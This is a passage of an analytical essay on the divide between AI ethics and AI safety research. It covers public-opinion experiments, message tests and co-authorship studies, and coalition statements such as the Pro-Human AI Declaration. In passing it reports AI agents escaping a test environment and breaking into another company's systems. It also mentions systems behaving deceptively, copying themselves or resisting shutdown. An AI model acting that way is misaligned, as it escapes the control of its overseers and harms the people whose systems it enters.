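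The experiments also differ from public debate in ways that limit the result. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspapers have been warning about AI for years. Participants could also raise their ratings of every risk at once, but an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and offered some a petition to sign, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

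In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or,'" almost the phrase Dan Hendrycks had used to defend the extinction statement. The safety community was pleased. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The post also objected that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media, but added that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result, which is a fair point in the study's favor. The post's verdict was still too broad, because the distraction argument also concerns research money and lawmakers' time, which the experiments did not measure.

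### Does a list of present harms weaken a warning about catastrophe?

The reverse question matters as much to people who draft joint statements. Someone who reads about lost jobs and loss of control in the same text might come away less worried about loss of control than someone who reads only about loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate dangers, but the main text of their article gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. None of their groups read about both kinds of risk.

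No published randomized experiment on this question seems to exist as of autumn 2026, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could show one group a warning about loss of control, a second group the same warning after several paragraphs on present harms, and a third the same number of words on present harms alone. They could then ask participants what they remembered of the danger and whether they would support a halt to training. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from studies that campaigners ran for their own purposes.

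In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The team comes from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and openly wants to mobilize the public behind rules on AI. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

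Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth, and finding it hard to care about things unconnected to their own lives.

They also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The search data suggest that warnings of extinction, though famous among journalists and officials, never held the wider public's interest for long, whereas supporters of the distraction argument assume that these warnings take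 up a large share of attention.

The result is less helpful to the ethics community than it first appears, because inequality, the theme closest to that community's work on discrimination, did poorly too, and none of the six themes was bias. Adding jobs and children to a petition about loss of control may therefore attract people whom adding discrimination would not. The method is also limited because it produces only a ranking. A respondent must call one of four messages the least compelling even if all four would move her to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also never combined two themes in one message.

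A preregistered, randomized British trial from March 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of any harm, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday concerns, because public anger about these will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Baum gave similar advice in 2018. This advice assumes that rules people demand because of jobs and chatbots for children will also cover a system that resists shutdown, which nobody has tested.

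Engagious, a messaging firm, came closest to testing a combined message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script that began with current problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then moved on to emerging problems and catastrophic ones. It ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

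In the first round, the script supported its warning about catastrophe by citing three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an event from that July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to the firm, the second round's groups found future dangers plausible, while the first round's groups had thought they sounded like fearmongering.

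This is encouraging for drafters of joint statements, since opening the script with present harms evidently did not prevent people from taking catastrophe seriously at the end, but the evidence is weak. Engagious had no control group, so nobody heard about catastrophe alone or first. The firm also changed several things between the rounds, including dropping a line about AI making people dumber, which users did not think applied to them, and acknowledging that the dangers sound like science fiction. The new example might have worked just as well in a script only about loss of control.

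Perhaps more important, participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This incompletely theorized agreement among ordinary voters suggests that organizers who want a specific law can leave the argument about extinction unresolved. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea than of any particular measure, which is another reason to write a precise action clause.

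### How often the two literatures deal with each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used their corpus of 3,555 papers to measure how often researchers in one community address the other's concerns. The corpus includes 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The other 1,780 are safety papers, many by researchers at 35 laboratories and other prominent authors. Some of the safety papers had not been peer reviewed.

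Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, and 4 if the relationship between the fields is its main subject. "Integration" is how far the paper brings both fields' concerns into one framework. It scores 4 if it offers a method or policy that serves both. They treated scores below 3 as low, which gave four modes, one for each combination of low and high scores.

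| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The total is 3,536 because 19 papers had no full text online. Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers, which reflects how specialized the researchers are and is probably a poor measure of hostility between the two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the dispute, but a low score does not show that anybody refused. A paper on how to train an image classifier with badly labeled photographs would count as disengaged even though its authors had no reason to discuss fairness.

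The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to assign the scores. They then checked all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the rarer modes, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had called disengaged. If two of those 100 were misclassified, the same error rate would mean about 67 misclassified papers among all those called disengaged, more than the number of papers in critical bridging. The counts of the rarer modes may therefore be too low.

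The model and the researchers also disagreed fairly often at first. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. After the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own judgments where they found those reasons justified, it rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These figures are respectable, but the second round of judgments was not independent of the model. A language model may also miss an indirect argument or mistake a polite citation for serious discussion.

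Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view of the problem outright. Safety papers were about twice as likely to include ethical concerns without discussing ethics researchers' views on them. A safety researcher who adds a sentence on fairness and an ethics researcher who attacks the idea of loss of control may each believe that only they have engaged with the other side.

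Papers outside the disengaged group also mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers (42 to 50 percent against 35 percent), but they less often offered a way to measure or reduce unfair outcomes (18 to 25 percent against 30 percent). These differences are not significant after correction, though they resemble the pattern in government declarations, whose signers recognize discrimination but commit to action on other issues.

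The four modes also help sort public texts. The statement on extinction fits disengagement because its 22 words omit the other community's concerns. The "Stochastic Parrots" team's reply to the pause letter mostly fits radical confrontation, although they welcomed one of the letter's proposals.

Statements that list both fields' concerns, such as the Bletchley Declaration, resemble compartmentalized coexistence, but they might score lower on the numerical scales. To reach a 3 for integration, a paper must argue that the two fields' concerns are connected, and the Bletchley Declaration only lists them one after the other.

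A many-reasons text could score much higher on integration, because a single demand that serves both communities earns a 4. But it would score low on engagement, because the organizers deliberately avoid the question of who is right. It would therefore also count as coexistence, even if it produced a good law. Stix and Maas would see that outcome as a success, so the scales are a poor guide to which statements work.

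Critical bridging requires people to say where they disagree and still propose something together. None of the joint statements up to early 2026 does both. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest. It describes the dispute over loss of control but leaves proposals to governments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that bridging might "dilute meaningful AI governance" in some settings.

They also point out that safeguards can conflict, which a list of concerns won't show. Researchers have found, for example, that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalized groups. A statement that asks for safer and fairer models assumes that companies can provide both.

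### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied which AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network linking co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers.

By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. They also traced the shortest chains of coauthors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 58.0 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, or about 46 people. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one community rose to 85.8 percent.

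Much of the 58 percent figure arises because any network with a few prolific members routes most of its chains through them, whether or not the network is divided. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1 percent still carried 52.9 percent of the chains, so the divide itself accounts for about five points. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps, against 21.5 percent with shuffled labels, which is a real but modest gap.

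About half of the 4,564 authors are "mixed", meaning that their papers contain keywords from both lists. A single keyword from the second list is enough, so many of them may have done no serious work in that field. But the two communities look less separate if these authors count as a middle group than if only the specialists count.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments divide people. The first is the distraction argument, which in their version leads to "deferred justice" because fairness has to wait until a speculative danger is gone. The second is what they call the scoping argument, in which engineers complain that ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what should change in a model or its training.

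The scoping argument could help explain why drafters give present harms the vaguer clauses, but it is unfair to much of the ethics community, whose demands have often been concrete. "Stochastic Parrots," for example, called for companies to disclose their training data, and a regulator could check that more easily than whether a model is aligned. Roytburg and Miller did not test whether either argument discourages collaboration, and separate university departments and funders might have that effect.

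### Whether a wider word would help

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to tying the word "safety" to extinction. They argue that doing so excludes people who work on safe systems for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction risk resist safety measures in general.

To show how broad the field is, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and added papers that cited influential works or were cited by them. They narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers and sorted these by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a system that fails when its data contain errors. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, a category that includes the few papers on existential risk.

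The review concludes that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, and that more people would support it if they saw it that way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reached a similar view by philosophical argument. The review adds evidence that much published work already fits this wider meaning of AI safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search method made a broad result likely, however. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and much ordinary engineering research uses "robust". They acknowledge that they also left out forums such as LessWrong and most unreviewed preprints, where researchers who worry about loss of control publish much of their work. The review is therefore good evidence of what journals and conferences publish using those words, but not of what self-described safety researchers consider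 most important.

Defining "safety" more broadly also makes it easier to hide priorities. The *Science* paper's demand for a third of research budgets has the same weakness. A company could report a large safety budget while spending all of it on work on noisy data and none on studying whether its models deceive their testers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that they do not mean to diminish existential risk, and a separate budget line for each kind of work would answer much of this objection. But funders would again have to decide how much each line receives, a decision the broader definition was supposed to make less divisive.

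The studies also did not measure whether talk of extinction turns people against safety measures. The Engagious focus groups suggest it may not, at least among American voters, since conservatives who doubted the warnings supported the proposed rules anyway. Researchers may react differently, because their reputations and grants depend on which problems are considered serious.

### Lawmakers, experts and budgets

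Critics have applied the distraction argument more to industry and government than to the public. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published on AlgorithmWatch's website, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies avoid regulation by filling the debate with possible future risks.

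A survey of the public cannot show whether the two concerns compete for lawmakers' attention. A lawmaker might spend the year on a bill about future models and neglect one about hiring software, even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as if they were human, likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

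Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyze the claim about institutions philosophically in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, breaking it into steps. Critics say that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues question the first step because they see a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT brought in the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about existential risk. They also doubt that more investment must reduce attention to present harms.

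They do accept that distraction could come from executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation, or from warnings that are very abstract, concern only systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly play down current harms. A joint statement avoids the last fault by naming current harms, but it can still help an executive avoid regulation if the only action it calls for concerns future models.

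Experts do not offer officials a clear ranking of AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists each chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by the centralization of power (23.5 percent), disinformation (22.1 percent), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6 percent each). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent on average, about half the share of the top choice.

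Unlike the rating scales in the Zurich experiments, this question forced people to choose, and they still divided their votes between the two communities' concerns. An inventory reflects that spread of opinion fairly well, but a finance ministry can't learn what to fund from either the inventory or the experts.

To find out whether governments have moved money or time from one concern to the other, someone would have to count the grants, hearings and regulators' staff devoted to each before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding and lobbying out of their 2026 study, though they suspect these may be the main causes of hostility between the fields. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT, released six months before that statement, gave governments a reason to spend more on every AI problem. A budget for present harms could therefore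 rise and still be smaller than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

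## September 2025 to spring 2026: coalition statements with many reasons

Campaigners appealed to concerns about both present harms and catastrophic risks before researchers had found out whether the two compete. Between September 2025 and March 2026 they published three texts meant to attract people with very different fears about AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Statement on Superintelligence each gave several reasons for one demand. Unions, churches and parents' groups endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which extended this approach to a platform of 33 principles.

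### How the design works

Signers of a statement with many reasons, unlike signers of the March 2023 pause letter, are not asked to share the organizers' view of AI. The drafters start with the measure they want and briefly list different fears that would each justify it.

A statement that lists many fears in support of one measure works only if the measure would help with each of them. If the measure is too vague, every signer pictures a different one, and the coalition may split when somebody has to write the law. If it is precise but deals with only one of the fears, the others are listed to attract signatures.

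### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) on September 22, 2025, to coincide with the United Nations General Assembly. The signers warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. They add that some systems have already behaved deceptively, and that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

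At the launch, The Verge counted more than 200 people and more than 70 organizations as signatories. The campaign's website later listed more than 300 people and more than 90 organizations. The people include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

Two of the signatories are better evidence of broader agreement than the totals are. Kate Crawford, who in 2016 had called warnings about superintelligence a distraction, signed a text that predicts AI may soon far surpass human abilities. Connected by Data, which helped organize the "missed opportunity" letter before Bletchley, signed as an organization, although that letter had called existential risks remote. The website doesn't give their reasons. Over those nine years, Crawford may have changed her mind about what AI can do, or she may have cared most about human rights and accepted the rest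 of the text.

Staff of AI companies signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Zhipu signed under its new name, Z.ai. METR lists it among the companies without the safety framework they promised in Seoul.

So many people could sign the call partly because it doesn't draw any lines. The organizers say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", which scientists and diplomats would have to define. Their examples come from both communities' lists. Governments might forbid social scoring, chatbots that pass for human, and the use of AI to make sexual images of children. They might also forbid systems that copy themselves without human authorization, or that operators cannot shut down immediately if they lose control. People who signed to protect children and people who signed to prevent self-copying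 agreed that governments should forbid something, and left the choice of what to forbid to later negotiations.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, presented this minimalism as a strength. He said in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) that countries that disagree about what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do". This is close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, except that they wanted the parties to settle on a particular measure.

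The organizers have since met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is too strong, since the same campaign convened all six workshops. Two of the subjects, manipulation and children's safety, overlap with present harms. But the list no longer includes mass unemployment and human rights violations, which the call gives as reasons. People who signed because of those concerns may find that the agreement they asked for doesn't address them.

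The call has produced few political results. The organizers had suggested that governments endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the summit's declaration contained none. The organizers also count JD Vance and Pope Francis among the leaders who support binding international guardrails. In Paris, Vance had attacked excessive regulation, and Francis died five months before the call's launch. The call's most useful feature is its deadline, because anyone can check at the end of 2026 whether governments have met it.

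### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree "that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports going ahead.

The reasons are outside the signed text, in a separate paragraph headed "Context". They are "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security, and "even potential human extinction". The institute writes only that the companies' plans have "raised concerns" of these kinds, so a signer need not share any particular one. In the pause letter, the institute had included its reasons in the text people signed.

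The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collects the signers' varied reasons for supporting the statement. Yoshua Bengio wants systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that will "groom our kids" and earn fortunes from advertising. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, writes about dignity and justice.

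Gordon-Levitt's complaint does not quite fit the demand, because a chatbot can exploit a child without being superintelligent, and the prohibition would not remove any such product from the market. The institute's own reasons all support the prohibition, since superintelligence might cause every harm listed, including unemployment, but none of them is a harm that AI already causes. The text attracts people who care about jobs and civil liberties but offers nothing to those whom existing systems have already hurt, so it is not a joint statement in the full sense.

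The demand would also be hard for a regulator to apply. The statement's page defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the press release says "most" such tasks, which is a lower bar. Neither version specifies which training run a company would have to cancel, or who would decide that scientists agree. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signers, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, though other signers probably thought they were asking for a ban.

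The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signers on the first day. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390, including about 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signers were more varied than those of any earlier text on extreme risk. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The press release names no one known mainly for research on discriminatory systems. The coalition had grown more visibly across political lines than across the divide between AI ethics and AI safety.

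A poll that the institute released with the statement found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, which counts everybody without an opinion as an opponent.

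### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

The Future of Life Institute's next text, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), covered far more topics. According to Hardin's press release of March 4, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, the coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. The declaration dates the meeting to January 26 to 28.

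Nguyen (2026) reported on the meeting for The Verge in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel without knowing who else the institute had invited. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had helped persuade Bernie Sanders to run for president, and people from Bannon's radio show. Tegmark had sent the invitations after a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting.

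The organizers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate views tend to take over such events because of the companies' size and money. In 2017, though, company researchers and executives had helped the institute write the Asilomar principles. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, said that some of those former colleagues now ran the corporations racing to build general AI.

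Participants' biographies on the Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting show that the organizers sought people from both communities. Some came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations working on misalignment, and from the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Others came from the American Civil Liberties Union and from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, whose representative works on how current AI systems affect people's lives. Another participant, Joann Bogard, is a campaigning parent whose 15-year-old son died in 2019 after trying a "choking challenge" that had spread on social media. The advocacy group Demand Progress used its representative's biography to argue that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever the reason, and that tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" helps neither.

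The participants voted on the principles, and even the least popular won 94 percent. That was above the 90 percent threshold at Asilomar, and the group was politically more varied. But the institute had picked the group, which did not include the companies that would have objected most. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised by how fast the participants agreed. One of the agreements he remembered, that AI alone should not run lethal weapons, did not become a principle of its own. On weapons, the published text forbids only AI designed to control weapons of mass destruction.

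### What the 33 principles cover

The 33 principles fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge (seven), avoiding concentration of power (six), protecting the human experience (seven), human agency and liberty (six), and the responsibility of AI companies (seven). *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn, gives the total as 34, probably because the draft on the institute's meeting page lists the principle that companies should be honest about what their systems can do under two themes.

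The themes do not separate present harms from catastrophic risk, so the table sorts the principles by their main subject.

| Main subject | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Control over advanced AI | 7 | Ban on superintelligence, off-switch, no systems designed to resist shutdown |
| Economic power, prosperity and work | 5 | No monopolies, democratic decisions about how AI changes work |
| Standards and duties for AI and its makers | 5 | Independent safety standards, no undue influence over regulators |
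| Mental health, relationships and independence | 4 | Testing chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts, no addictive design |
| Honesty about AI | 3 | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Privacy and liberty | 3 | Right to delete personal data from training sets |
| Legal liability | 3 | Liability of developers for defects |
| Children | 2 | No exploitation of children's emotional attachment |
| Legal status of AI | 1 | No legal personhood |

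Some placements are debatable. The first row includes a principle against locking humanity into a future it cannot change, which the drafters put under concentration of power. Two rows overlap because one of the liability principles also concerns children.

Control over advanced AI comes first on the list and takes up about a fifth of it, more than any other subject. The drafters want nobody to design AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, "resist shutdown", or control weapons of mass destruction. These demands resemble the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing in 2024, and they are specific enough for a tester to use, even though the list is long.

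The drafters never use the word "misalignment" or explain why a system might resist being shut down. This omission affects the wording of the rule, which applies to what developers design. The safety community's main fear is that a system will acquire such abilities and aims in training without anyone designing them. If a model learned to resist shutdown that way, its developer could argue that it had complied. The principle on off-switches partly closes this gap by requiring that operators always be able to shut down powerful systems promptly.

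The declaration also changed one word of the ban it took from the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement required a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, while the declaration requires a consensus that it *can* be. The newer condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a particular company will use it.

On present harms, the declaration is strongest on children and chatbots. It asks that chatbots be tested before release, "like drugs", for their effects on users' mental health. It is weak on work, which only one principle mentions, and that principle concerns who should decide about large changes. Neither its 33 principles nor the 23 from Asilomar mention discrimination or bias. A patient whom a health algorithm overlooked could use the principles on liability and on explaining failures, but none of the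 principles mentions her problem.

### "The spirit of" the principles

The signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles" but do not endorse the text word for word. Only the institute signed the preamble, in which it attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to replace humanity.

This clause made the coalition possible, but it makes each signature harder to interpret. The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes a fairer internet, strongly supported the declaration's vision but added that provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, attached a longer supplement. It affirmed the five themes by title and focused on work, demanding collective bargaining, protection of copyright and civil rights, and a say for workers in AI research. It warned against "dangerous, discriminatory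 and anti-worker outcomes", a phrase that does not appear in the main text. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and it did not mention superintelligence.

A lawmaker therefore cannot assume that every signer wants the ban. Bannon and Weingarten have agreed that humans should stay in charge, and perhaps on little else that a bill would have to specify. Still, the document's third principle is a prohibition on superintelligence, and an organization that considered this a distraction could have declined to sign. Some of those that took part in New Orleans seem to have declined. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center are not on the published list of endorsing organizations. Neither is the conservative Heritage Foundation, which also sent people, so their reasons probably differ.

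### One clause for children and for catastrophe

Under one principle, executives "responsible for prohibited child-targeted systems or ones causing catastrophic harm" would face criminal penalties. This is the declaration's clearest example of a single clause that addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks. A grieving parent and a researcher worried about loss of control both want the person who decides to release a system to face personal consequences.

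For children, the offense is running a forbidden kind of product, so once lawmakers have defined what is forbidden, a prosecutor could act before anyone gets hurt, but for catastrophes, the offense begins only when the harm has happened. That may be adequate for a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. It is useless after a permanent loss of human control, when there may be no court to hold the trial, and the threat of prosecution deters only executives who believe that such an outcome is possible. Penalties for breaking the ban on superintelligence would serve the safety community better, but the declaration does not ask for them.

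### Who endorsed it

By autumn 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) showed 908 individual signers and 313 organizations on its website. The number of organizations is generous. The published list names more than a dozen of them twice, CeSIA among them, and includes a photography business and several small consultancies. The larger names matter more:

- unions: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA;
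- religious groups: the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, with the president of the National Association of Evangelicals signing as an individual;
- child-safety groups: Parents RISE!, the Heat Initiative and the Safe AI for Children Alliance;
- AI safety groups: ControlAI, Pause AI, CeSIA and Encode, the youth organization behind "AI 2030".

The Seismic Foundation, which had found in tests that messages about jobs and children were more compelling than messages about extinction, also signed. Nguyen wrote that she had never seen a broader range of signatories on a political document.

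Meredith Whittaker's signature is the most informative for the dispute between the two communities. In 2023 she had dismissed the executives who signed the extinction statement as performing theater. The Declaration came from a meeting that excluded such executives, and its proposed monopoly controls and legal liability would cost them money. Her long campaign for privacy gives her reasons to sign that are unrelated to superintelligence, and the "spirit" clause lets her sign for those reasons alone. But among the documents discussed here, this is the first she signed that opens with loss of control.

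The company executives soon began to join. The website now lists Mustafa Suleyman, who cofounded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division, among its four headline names, though the institute had not mentioned him in its March announcement. An executive gives up little by promising to agree with the spirit of a ban, as the extinction statement had already shown.

Ekō also turned the declaration into a public petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its organizers wrote that AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out", but those four words were their only mention of catastrophe. Most of their appeal was about surveillance, addicted children, propaganda, and rising energy and healthcare bills, and the declaration does not mention the bills. Each step from the drafters to the general public added more everyday reasons.

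### The organizers' poll

The institute tested the principles on voters before publishing them. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters, which the institute ran with the firm Tavern Research on February 19 and 20. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size, so the pollsters had to weight the answers heavily to make the group resemble the electorate.

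In the best-known result, 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for it. Nine percent disagreed, and the other 22 percent presumably had no firm view.

The wording favors the sponsor. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with waiting until something is safe, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. The question left out the usual counterarguments, that China might get there first or that a delay might postpone medical advances. The institute's broader questions presented both sides but combined several issues in each. Eighty percent preferred a future with humans in charge, children protected, privacy rights and accountable companies, and 10 percent preferred fast progress with few rules. A voter who wanted protection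 for children and fast progress in medicine had no option that fit. The question on criminal penalties, which 77 percent supported, also combined children and catastrophe, so it cannot show whether voters would punish executives for either one alone.

Even so, it is useful to compare answers within the poll, because all the principles had the same sympathetic sponsor. Agreement reached 85 percent for human authority to override AI, 83 percent for an off-switch and 77 percent for protecting children from exploitation. The ban on superintelligence scored lowest of the individual principles in the institute's summary. Trippenbach and colleagues had found that messages about existential risk persuade people least. The poll suggests that voters still like concrete measures against loss of control at least as much as measures for children, as long as they aren't asked to think about extinction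 or unfamiliar kinds of AI.

Support also crossed party lines, with 89 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73 percent of Trump voters choosing the future with humans in charge. The Engagious focus groups later that year had similar results, which support the direction of this finding more than the exact percentages.

### AI safety groups sign a letter about workers

A fair test of an alliance is whether its members also sign statements that do nothing for their own cause. In spring 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, and three partners sent Congress a letter, reproduced in the institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signers warn that employers' use of AI may put workers at risk of discrimination, violate their privacy and threaten their livelihoods. They ask for a federal law centered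 on workers' rights that sets "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can go further. They do not mention loss of control or any other catastrophe.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, three groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the letter. The institute joined after the letter had gone to Congress, and its name appeared on the page on May 7. It had left discrimination out of both the pause letter and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but this letter mentions discrimination in its second sentence.

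Besides solidarity, the safety groups had a direct interest in signing the letter, which attacks President Trump's executive order meant to block states from regulating AI. While Congress does nothing, state laws are the most likely source of rules for frontier models. Defending those laws is the kind of shared measure that Stix and Maas were looking for. The groups' interest doesn't make their signatures insincere, but signing was less of a sacrifice than it first appears.

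As in the summer of 2023, AI safety groups were readier to support a text about present harms than civil-rights groups were to support one that includes a ban on superintelligence. Seven organizations endorsed both the workers' letter and the declaration, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the teachers' union and the consumer group Public Citizen. Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights signed the letter but are not among the declaration's published endorsers. The AFL-CIO itself also signed only the letter. The institute at first told The Verge that the federation had signed the declaration too, and The Verge had to print a correction.

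### Objections to the coalition

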